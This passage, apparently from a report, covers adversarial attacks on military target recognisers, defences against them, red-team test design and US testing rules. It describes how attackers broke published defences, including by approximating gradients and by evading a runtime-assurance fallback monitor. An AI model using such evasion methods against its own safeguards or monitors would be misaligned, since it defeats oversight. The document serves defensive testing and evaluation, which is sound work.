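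Brau and colleagues describe a faster alternative, a network designed so that its scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. One run is enough to certify a safe length, which is the top score's lead over the second divided by √2 times the rate limit. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, such a network certified a length of 0.24. An ordinary network's top score had a large lead on the same photograph, but a change of length 0.07 or less erased it.

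Any certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues cite a check that found exploitable faults in one such program. In a demonstration, the program certified over 98% of a set of handwritten digits even though adversarial examples existed within the certified length.

### Defences against patches

Certificates for patches use a different *threat model*, meaning the defender's stated assumptions about what the opponent knows, wants and can change. Here the opponent may alter pixels by any amount, but only inside an area of limited size. The defender can then look for the right label by covering parts of the image.

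PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, slides a mask over the image in steps small enough that at least one position hides the whole patch. If the classifier gives the same label every time, the software accepts that label, because at least one of the masked images had no patch in view. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask, in each position in turn, to every masked image that produced a minority label. It accepts a minority label that stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority label.

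The guarantee applies to images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. For these images, once one mask hides the patch, adding a second mask can't change the correct label. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the patch causes a wrong label, a second mask that hides the patch corrects the label. Researchers are still refining the approach. *CertMask* (2025) covers how best to place the masks, and *MRCert* (2026) covers certificates for images that already contain a patch.

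This works for a sticker on part of a vehicle but not for camouflage that covers all of it, because a mask that hides the pattern also hides the vehicle. Other defences make fewer assumptions but offer no guarantee. They try to find and remove the patch, for example by looking for unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels or for areas that a model trained on ordinary pictures reproduces poorly.

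*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine uncertified patch defences and two certified ones. The main test used 13 kinds of attack to hide people from 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average precision (AP) for people was 31. The best three uncertified defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76. In a separate test with one patch per scene, the two certified defences raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 44 to about 71, compared with 85 to 86 for the best three uncertified defences. The certified defences also need limits on the number and size of patches, and the computation required by one of them, ObjectSeeker, rises exponentially with the number of patches.

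Some of these defences would be hard to use on a drone. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, and the Scaleout drone would fly 600 metres in that time. PAD also no longer outperformed the other defences when Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them from up to 9 metres away. It often mistook people for patches and erased them too, which causes the false negatives it should prevent.

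Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to remove, and most of the defences improved the AP only slightly against two kinds of them. These patches also lowered the AP less before any defence was applied, to between 71 and 73, so an opponent who uses them is less able to deceive the recogniser but more likely to get past the defence.

### How attackers broke published defences

In many of these tests, the attacker calculated the pattern without accounting for the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. One of the nine uncertified defences, LGS, looks for sharp changes between pixels. Zheng and colleagues describe how an attacker can get past it by adding a penalty for such changes when calculating the patch.

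Many published defences have failed in this way or under better-tuned versions of existing attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the inventors of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier tests had overstated their resistance, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. Three defences on RobustBench correctly label 89% to 94% of unaltered photographs but less than 0.3% of those altered by an attack.

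A common reason is that the defence makes the gradient useless without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of a few levels before the image reaches the model. A tiny change usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A larger change can still make the model misclassify the image. The attacker therefore runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function.

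Testers used this kind of substitution against MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a model that has already been through adversarial training. The combined model scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under the standard attacks, which would have been a record. Its score fell to 73.1% under the adapted attacks, slightly below the best model without the added operation. Another defence on the list fell from 71% to 64% when testers also used attacks calculated on the model it was built from.

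An attack's low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a good defence. Before relying on a defence, a deployer should find out whether the testers knew how it worked, adapted their attacks to it, and tried attacks that use no gradients or that were developed on an undefended copy of the recogniser.

The same caution applies to the better results that Zheng and colleagues report. PAD and another defence, DIFFender, resisted adaptive attacks relatively well. The researchers attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, but both make gradients hard to use, so a more determined attacker might still succeed. There is better reason to trust Zmask and Jedi because they look for properties that patches need in order to work, such as unusually strong responses inside the detector, and an attacker who suppresses those properties weakens the patch. However, these two were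 among the less effective defences against ordinary attacks, with average APs of 57 and 59.

### Varied training data

A deployer can also prepare a recogniser by training it on camouflage, decoys and unusual paint, without calculating an attack at every training step. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on testing AI for the Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions. It also suggests training on weaknesses found by red teams, testers who play the opponent.

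Zheng and colleagues measured how much variety in the training patches helps. They retrained three patch-finding defences on a large, varied collection of patches, then tested them on two designs that were not in it, a cloak and a T-shirt.

| Defence | Cloak, AP before | Cloak, AP after | T-shirt, AP before | T-shirt, AP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 71 | 34 | 64 |
| Adyolo | 18 | 22 | 8 | 38 |
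| NAPGuard | 52 | 73 | 50 | 71 |

The gains show that a defence trained on varied examples can generalise, although Adyolo still failed against the cloak. Military developers might benefit similarly from training on many arbitrary paint schemes, but the experiment used digital images of people and retrained the patch finders, not the detectors.

Decoys need their own label in the training data. For example, a recogniser could learn that a painted outline of a bomber casts no shadow and report it as a decoy. It can't learn a difference that the sensor doesn't record, so a recogniser with only a daytime camera can't distinguish a tank from a dummy that looks identical to that camera.

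### A second type of sensor

A thermal camera or radar may record the missing difference, but the benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors.

Suppose a pattern makes the daytime camera miss a vehicle 80% of the time, while a thermal camera, which the pattern doesn't affect, misses it 10% of the time. Suppose also that a dummy deceives the daytime camera 80% of the time and the thermal camera 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, two simple rules give opposite results:

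| Rule | Real vehicle missed | Dummy reported as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Report what either sensor detects | 8% | 82% |
| Report only what both detect | 82% | 8% |

An opponent who deceives one sensor can create a false target if the system accepts a detection from either sensor, or hide a vehicle if it requires both to detect the target. Accepting either detection suits a search system if people have time to check its reports. An autonomous weapon should generally require both, because a false positive may kill someone, even though this makes real targets easier to hide. Software that weighs both sensors' scores can do better than either rule, but only if it can identify which sensor is reliable.

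The two cameras' errors may not be independent, either. A net or thick foliage can hide a vehicle from both cameras, and a dummy with a heater inside may deceive both. The figures in the table are therefore a best case for a second sensor.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

A recogniser that could detect out-of-distribution images could flag them for help instead of returning a guess. The National Academies conclude that current models cannot detect such images reliably. They recommend separate monitors that check for a drop in performance during use, and say that testers should deliberately make the model fail to see whether the monitor detects it. Correct labels are not available in the field, so a monitor would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in the number of vehicles detected or a disagreement between sensors.

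Even a good alarm can produce mostly false warnings if attacks are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of vehicles with an attack pattern and 5% of those without. If one vehicle in 1,000 carries a pattern, about 98% of the warnings will be false, and operators may soon ignore them. If half the vehicles carry patterns, about 95% of the warnings will be correct. The alarm is therefore more useful after an opponent has painted patterns on much of its fleet than when only a few vehicles carry them.

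The deployer also has to decide what happens after a warning. An advisory system can send the image to a person. An autonomous weapon can break off its attack, which protects bystanders but also lets the opponent protect a truck with any paint unusual enough to trigger a warning.

### The operator as a safeguard

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes human control as a fail-safe. Researchers have made a model mistake a slightly altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich, and the article argues that a human operator would never make that mistake. With most published attack patterns, people still see a turtle, a truck with stripes or a person holding a colourful square. Operators can therefore correct many of the recogniser's false positives, but they will miss its false negatives if they check only what it has marked.

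Some attacks deceive people too. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers attacked photographs that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that people would give the original label to only about 90% of all attacked photographs, because the attack changes the rest so much that the label no longer fits. The photographs were tiny, but a distant soldier also appears tiny in a drone's video. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite research by Gaziv and colleagues showing that images designed to fool hardened models deceive people more easily. Adversarial training may therefore remove the errors that an operator would most easily catch and leave more of those the operator would share.

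Images calculated to fool ordinary models can also deceive people, but only if they have limited time to look, according to a 2018 study that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. A Hornet operator has five to nine seconds between lock-on and impact. At Maven's reported pace of one target every four minutes, one person would have ample time if they only had to look at a picture, but not if they also had to check for civilians nearby and choose a weapon.

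People may also trust the machine too much. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The US Defense Science Board later reported that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. The case shows that a person in charge may not question a false alarm, although the Patriot did not use a modern recogniser and nobody had tried to deceive it.

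How carefully operators check detections can matter as much as how good the recogniser is. At the lower threshold in Venkat and Anjali's search test, 62 of every 100 detections were false. If an operator accepts all 38 correct detections and rejects 95% of the false ones, about 3 false detections remain, or 7% of those accepted. A hurried or trusting operator who rejects only 70% of the false ones lets through about 19, or a third of those accepted. These rejection rates are invented, and Amoroso and colleagues cite no experiment that measured actual rates for operators checking a recogniser under attack.

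Software that explains its output may not help, because an opponent can attack the explanation as well. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but the explanation attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on that explanation might reject a correct detection, so the system should also show the original image and, where possible, a view from another sensor.

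## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Before fielding a recogniser, the deployer needs to know how often the software and the people who check it will make mistakes. Ordinary statistical testing can estimate this for scenes that arise by chance. But an opponent looks for scenes on which the recogniser fails, so the deployer also needs a test in which somebody plays the opponent.

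### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose testers show the recogniser 300 vehicles, chosen at random from the scenes in which the deployer expects to use it, and it identifies every one. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5%, as for the printed decal that failed 21 times, gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

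The limit applies only to scenes collected from the same source and in the same way as the test scenes. If the testers collected all 300 scenes in summer, it does not apply to scenes with snow. If all 300 came from a single flight, successive frames are so similar that they provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials.

Now suppose the recogniser fails on one natural scene in a million, perhaps a truck at an odd angle with a particular shadow across it. The chance that 300 random scenes include such a failure is

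1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If a failure occurs in one in a million random scenes, testers would need about 3 million scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Such a rare failure hardly matters in ordinary use. But an opponent who discovers it can try to recreate the appearance that causes it on every truck, and the recogniser may then fail most of the time. The result of the 300 trials is still correct for the mix of scenes tested, but that is no longer the mix in which the recogniser is being used.

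An opponent who can see the software's confidence score can search for a failure instead of guessing. Suppose a truck has 20 panels, each painted either light or dark, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible paint schemes hides it. Trying 300 schemes at random has about a 0.03% chance of success. But if each panel affects the score independently, the opponent can change one panel at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. This takes 21 trials, one for the original scheme and one for each panel. In a real recogniser the panels' effects would interact, so the search would take longer and might miss the best scheme, but it would still be much faster than guessing.

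The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the average, they can use a standard method called design of experiments, in which they test the system at a spread of chosen conditions and estimate how it performs between them. This method suits aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly and engineers know the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a recogniser will fail, and it may fail between two conditions at which it worked. The guidebook warns that the method therefore tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are. To find the worst cases, it suggests sequential red-teaming, in which testers use the result of each attack to choose the next.

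### The threat model and the operating conditions

An adversarial test starts with a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the opponent. For a drone that hunts supply trucks, testers might assume that the opponent wants to hide the trucks, can repaint them and hang nets on them, knows what kind of camera the drone carries, and has recovered a crashed drone but not extracted its software. Changing any of these assumptions changes the test. An opponent with the software could calculate a camouflage pattern instead of guessing one. If the opponent wanted to draw fire onto civilians, the testers would have to look for false positives.

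In 2023, the National Academies recommended that the US Air Force study two kinds of opponent. One cannot break into the Air Force's computer systems and relies on camouflage and concealment. The other tries to break in and then uses a variety of attacks. The National Academies put network security first because they considered attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's existing protections.

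That judgement is reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but less so for one on a drone that may crash on the opponent's side, as the Molniyas with their unencrypted computers did. The National Academies' formal finding also describes existing research as if all the attacks needed such access. Yet the same chapter says that an opponent can alter the surroundings without access, and that a pattern calculated on one model may work on another. Anyone who planned tests from the finding alone would omit attacks that need no access to the model, such as the striped truck.

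The National Academies also want the Air Force to apply "zero trust" to all its AI systems, meaning that every user, device and data source must keep proving its identity. This could stop an intruder from altering the drone's video, but it would not stop an opponent from painting a truck to deceive the recogniser, because a genuine camera would still send an accurate picture of the painted truck.

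The testers then have to decide what counts as a failure, which depends on the mission. The National Academies point out that a system for selecting targets may need few false positives, while a surveillance system may need few false negatives. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical weapons alarm whose developer earns more for detecting more attacks. The developer would then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that the alarm might go off too often to be usable. A truck detector could likewise pass a camouflage test by reporting every shed as a truck. To prevent this, testers should fix the confidence threshold before the test and count both kinds of error at that threshold.

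The operating conditions are the distances, angles, weather, light and sensors that the recogniser will work with once deployed. Just five distances, four angles, three kinds of light and two sensors make 120 combinations. Testers need 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, so covering every combination would take 7,080 trials for a single paint scheme. They can run most of these in simulation and save the outdoor trials for combinations that are common in use or looked dangerous in the simulator.

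### What the red team gets

The red team's findings depend on its access, time and materials. A team with a colour printer and one afternoon will probably find less than a team with a truck, a month and the recogniser's parameters. Nobody can tell whether a failed attack reflects a strong recogniser or a weak red team without knowing what resources the team had.

Planners can give the test team more access in stages. The team first works only with what an opponent could observe from outside, then with a copy of the recogniser that it can run, and finally with the recogniser's parameters. An attack that works at the first stage is an urgent problem, but if it works only with the parameters, protecting the hardware may be enough for now. The last stage is worth including even if a leak seems unlikely, because it shows how vulnerable the recogniser would be if an opponent captured a drone.

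The team also has to know about the defences, including any fallback system, and be free to adapt to them, since many published defences failed as soon as attackers took them into account. The Department of Defense describes *runtime assurance*, in which a decision module switches from the trained model to a simpler, more dependable one when the trained model's output appears unreliable. A red team could look for a pattern that makes the trained model err without triggering the switch. It could also try to trigger the switch constantly, leaving the deployer with the less capable model. The Department advises testers to check that the module detects unreliable output in real time, that it switches quickly enough and that the simpler model can do the job.

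Searching for the worst pattern creates a statistical problem of its own. Suppose a red team tries 50 paint schemes 20 times each, and every scheme really hides the truck 10% of the time. A given scheme has a 4.3% chance of succeeding at least five times out of 20. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.043)^50 ≈ 0.89

The team would probably report a pattern as working at least 25% of the time, even though it is no better than the others. Testers should therefore retest the winning pattern on new views before reporting a success rate. They should also test ordinary paint or a random pattern under the same conditions as a control.

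### From simulation to real objects

Most of the search for evasion attacks has to take place in a simulator, because testers can repaint a simulated truck in seconds. According to the Department of Defense, the automated tools for this kind of step-by-step adversarial testing are all designed for testers who have an approved simulated environment. How well the results apply to real targets depends on how accurate the simulation is.

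*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a civilian study in which researchers placed calculated patches on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested a detector on images from several viewpoints. They chose trucks because flat patches fit on flat sides, so the results may not carry over to a vehicle with a more complicated shape. In a separate test on ordinary images, they included grey, white and random patches as controls.

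*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* describes an evaluation in a Pentagon research programme that also used CARLA. As a further shortcut, the testers added the patches to finished images instead of placing them in the simulated scene. Patches added this way can keep their exact colours because they aren't subject to the simulated light and camera.

Almost all the evidence on attacks against radar-based recognisers comes from simulation. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a recogniser that uses synthetic aperture radar, although researchers routinely call their simulated attacks "physical". To find out whether metal reflectors can hide an opponent's vehicles, a deployer will have to put reflectors on real vehicles and fly a radar over them.

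Testers should repeat some simulated cases with real objects, including cases in which the pattern failed, to find out how far to trust the simulator. If they take only the successful patterns outdoors, they will learn which of those fail in reality, but they will miss any that work only in reality, such as paint whose glare in sunlight hides a truck that the system detected in simulation.

Live tests usually provide too few trials to be sufficient evidence on their own. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from simulations and live tests throughout a system's development. Test results are hard to combine at the Pentagon because different organisations run the contractor's tests, the government's developmental tests and the final operational tests, and the tests differ in their aims and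 realism.

When testers combine simulated and outdoor trials, the estimated miss rate can depend heavily on how much weight they give the simulation. Suppose a recogniser misses 100 of 1,000 repainted trucks in a simulator and 6 of 20 outdoors. If the testers count the simulation as 20 outdoor trials, it contributes 2 misses, and the combined miss rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. If they count it as 200, it contributes 20 misses, and the combined rate is 26 out of 220, or about 12%. Testers should therefore publish the two results separately and explain the weight they chose.

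The same applies to distance, angle and sensor. The printable decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated succeeded about 25% of the time on average across the four height ranges. An operator who saw only that average would not know that the danger is at close range.

### What GARD and SABER have produced

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on such attacks. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), earlier defences were brittle because of weak testing and a focus on individual attacks.

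GARD's most lasting products are probably its testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed for repeating attacks on defended models, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. It also lists a collection of images for studying printed patches, and training material with "test dummies", which are examples of common defences. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists Armory and the toolbox among its testing tools.

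Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, told an audience in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise and physical attacks. Some of the published results are less encouraging. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives the success rates of two patch attacks, each on 100 test items:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 99% | 99% |
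| Robust DPatch | 56% | 61% |

The defence made no difference to the first attack. The five-point rise for the second could easily be chance with only 100 items. These results are baselines for comparison, so they do not refute Turek's claim about GARD's best defences, but they show why a deployer should ask for a particular defence's test results before installing it.

GARD left open how well such attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for the second programme, says that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes laboratory results as a large upper bound on how effective attacks can be. That is fair for a particular pattern, which will rarely work better outdoors than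 on a screen, but an opponent could exceed the bound by designing a different pattern or combining the pattern with another kind of attack.

SABER is meant to create a red team that can test whole systems in realistic surroundings. The plan allows four months for preparation, then nine months for each of two exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a small rotary-wing drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments. The first uses only existing methods and provides a baseline, and the other three use tools the contractors have developed.

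The rules are stricter than in most laboratory studies. The call does not guarantee the red team passwords, model parameters or hidden access to sensors before an attack. If the team places a patch in a field, it has to cope with weather, glare and camera angle. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and that each experiment will last at least seven days. The team also has to consider how its attacks affect several sensors.

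Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's slides, gives a formula for how effective the red team is:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team.

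Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's average speed, so P is 0.5, while T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, R is 1/0.44, or about 2.27. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, R rises to 1/0.40, or 2.5. That 10% improvement meets SABER's goal for the second experiment, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. It makes sense to count time and cost because an opponent cares about both, but a deployer needs to see the three parts separately to tell whether the vehicle is easily deceived or the attack is just quick to prepare or inexpensive.

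Measuring a vehicle's speed and completed missions has a clear advantage over measuring its detector's average precision, because some recognition errors stop the vehicle while others do no harm. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says earlier work focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings.

No SABER results appear to be public. DARPA classifies the programme as secret and must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see detailed results. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 that includes taking part in field tests, and Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. The programme does not develop defences, but its red team will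 tell the owners of the tested systems what it finds.

In February 2025 the Department of Defense suggested red-teaming to find worst cases. A month later, however, Bastian told potential contractors in SABER's slides that the Department still had no test ground where AI red teams could combine physical and digital attacks, no adequate tools for those teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

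### Objections to adversarial testing

Some people object that such testing would never end, because an opponent can always invent another pattern. The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and the National Academies say that testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger. RAND argues from the history of electronic warfare that no system is invulnerable and that the side that reacts faster gains an advantage.

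Testing before deployment cannot show that a recogniser is completely secure, but it is still worth doing. A red team can test the recogniser until its budget runs out. If the team deceives the recogniser, the test has proved that a weakness exists. If it fails, the deployer has learned only that a team with those resources did not find one, which is still useful if a real opponent would have similar resources.

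RAND's point about speed also suggests when to stop searching for new attacks. If the red team finds a new working paint scheme every week, but the deployer takes six weeks to retrain and reissue the recogniser, finding a tenth scheme would add little. The deployer would gain more by updating the recogniser faster or having people watch more of the video.

Narrower claims are also easier to support by testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a system is acceptable from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two. The paper covers AI agents and excludes older kinds of machine learning, but the distinction applies equally to recognisers. No test could support the claim that a recogniser resists camouflage in general, but a few hundred trials could support the claim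 that it finds at least 80% of repainted trucks by daylight from within 300 metres, provided the argument explains why the test trucks resemble those the opponent will paint.

Lack of access to data is a more practical obstacle. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* explains that the companies that develop military AI are separate from the government organisations that test it. The companies have training data that the Pentagon may have no rights to, and the Pentagon has secret data that it may not be able to share with the companies. The Pentagon warns that contractual rights to the data can affect how testers plan their work. The deployer should therefore write access for testers into the contract, since it has little leverage after it has paid.

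Testers can still do a great deal after the contract is signed. They can test repainted trucks outdoors with only the finished product and its output. The contractor's engineers could carry out white-box attacks while government testers watch. The red team could also develop attacks on a substitute model and try them on the recogniser, although these transfer attacks alone can make the recogniser look safer than it is.

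Better testing tools may make access easier. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that US agencies wanted a common system for evaluating AI that would run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. The design includes a standard interface for models, which could let testers examine a contractor's model without sending the contractor secret images.

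The third complaint is that testing delays equipment that soldiers need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that testing can make purchasing more efficient by eliminating weak systems. The Department of Defense similarly expects early testing to prevent expensive redesign. Both claims are plausible for a programme that lasts several years, but these benefits do little for a unit that needs a drone next week.

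A nine-month exercise like SABER's would be far too slow for that unit, because in Ukraine a second pattern appeared on Russian trucks within days of the first. Painting a few trucks in arbitrary designs and filming them from the air might take a week. The deployer could then field the drone with an operator who watches all the video, and let the software search unattended only after a longer test. This still involves some delay, but the most thorough testing would come before the use in which an undetected error would do the most harm.

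### What a test record should contain

Other people can judge a test only if there is a record of what the testers did. The Department of Defense recommends two documents that developers can supply for this record. A *model card* describes the type of model, its intended uses and its known weaknesses. A *data card* describes where the training data came from, when and why it was collected, how the developers processed it and what it lacks. The testers have to document the test itself.

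| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Recogniser | Model version, confidence threshold, sensors, defences and the operator's role |
| Threat model | What the opponent knows, wants and can change |
| Red team | Its skills, access, working days, materials and computing |
| Conditions | Distances, angles, light, weather and movement, including those not tested |
| Attempts | Every pattern tried, how the team chose the best one and whether it worked again on new views |
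| Comparison | Results for ordinary vehicles and for random patterns under the same conditions |
| Results | Numbers of trials, false negatives and false positives for each condition, with the uncertainty |
| Simulation | Which results are simulated and how closely real objects matched them |
| Validity | Changes to the model, sensor or opponent that would require a new test |

The number of trials matters as much as the percentage. A record might state that version 4 of a recogniser missed 31 of 60 repainted trucks from 100 to 200 metres in daylight, compared with 4 of 60 ordinary ones. It might add that a team of three had worked on the paint scheme for ten days without access to the model. A reader could then work out the uncertainty, see how much the paint increased the miss rate and judge whether an opponent could do the same, which would not be possible from a score such as "Robust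 to camouflage: 85%".

A full record would also be useful to an opponent. The National Academies warn that an adversary who merely sees the training and test data can use them to find ways to make the system fail. This is a good reason to keep the patterns and images secret, but independent reviewers outside the project can still read the full record if they have security clearance. The deployer can also publish the threat model, the red team's budget and the kinds of conditions it tested without revealing which pattern worked.

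## What military rules require before a system is fielded

Military rules determine whether a flaw found by a red team, such as stripes that hide a truck from the recogniser, must be fixed before troops receive the system. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They do not cover unarmed aircraft or software that is not part of a weapon system, so they may not cover an advisory system such as Maven.

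### The testing duties in Directive 3000.09

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its methods in response to the weapon, so tests on trucks in their usual green paint would not be enough. The word "practicable" limits what testers have to try. Striped paint is clearly practicable, since Russian crews have used it. It is less clear whether a pattern calculated from stolen model parameters would count, and the directive defines neither "realistic" nor "practicable".

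The armed services must also design the AI to withstand adversarial attacks and *spoofing*, the use of false signals. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Speed matters against an opponent who keeps repainting its trucks, but the directive requires only "sufficient rapidity" and sets no time limit.

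The directive's definition of failure includes errors caused by decoys and other enemy countermeasures, so a deployer cannot excuse an error by blaming the enemy. However, "minimizing" failures means reducing *unintended engagements* to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. False positives therefore count directly, while false negatives count only if the recogniser misses so many targets that the weapon can't carry out the mission.

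Testers have to verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a particular test may be narrower than the general duty behind it. If the requirements cover rain and darkness but not paint, a recogniser could pass without being tested on a repainted truck. The duty to test against adaptive adversaries should prevent that, but only if somebody turns it into specific paint schemes, distances and error rates before the tests begin.

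### Who approves a weapon and when it needs a new review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the developers have planned tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. In the second, they check that the tests took place.

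Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are several kinds of defensive weapon, such as a gun that shoots down incoming drones at a base while an operator supervises. All of these weapons must still be tested, but lower-ranking officials can decide whether to approve them.

A weapon's category depends partly on how a force chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says some weapons that can operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. If the US Army bought the Hornet, it would need no senior review as long as an operator picked every truck. It would need one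 if the drone could also pick trucks by itself, although the recogniser would be equally vulnerable to stripes in both cases.

A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that the operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the recogniser has to determine whether each tank belonged to the formation. The directive doesn't settle whether the operator would still count as having selected those targets.

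A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from what officials approved. The difference may be in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures". Whether striped trucks count as a substantial difference depends on the earlier approval. Stripes would probably fall outside an approval that covered only trucks in standard paint, but an approval that covered "camouflaged vehicles" could include almost any pattern, even one the testers had never tried.

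The wording also leaves a loophole, because it refers to modified versions and variants. An opponent's painting stripes on a truck does not modify the weapon. On a strict reading, the deployer could therefore keep using the old recogniser, and would need a new review only after substantially changing the software to deal with the stripes. Until then, the service that owns the weapon has the weaker duty of monitoring whether changes in the weapon's surroundings call for more testing, which need not lead to a new decision by the three officials.

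The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements are in a separate section of the directive and still apply, but the waiver removes the senior officials' check on whether they have been met.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

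### Whether the 2023 directive still applies

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the result, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

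### American changes to testing since 2025

The Pentagon has weakened the system that enforces the directive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the most important weapons have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The armed services can still test their own weapons, but fewer independent experts will be available to challenge the results.

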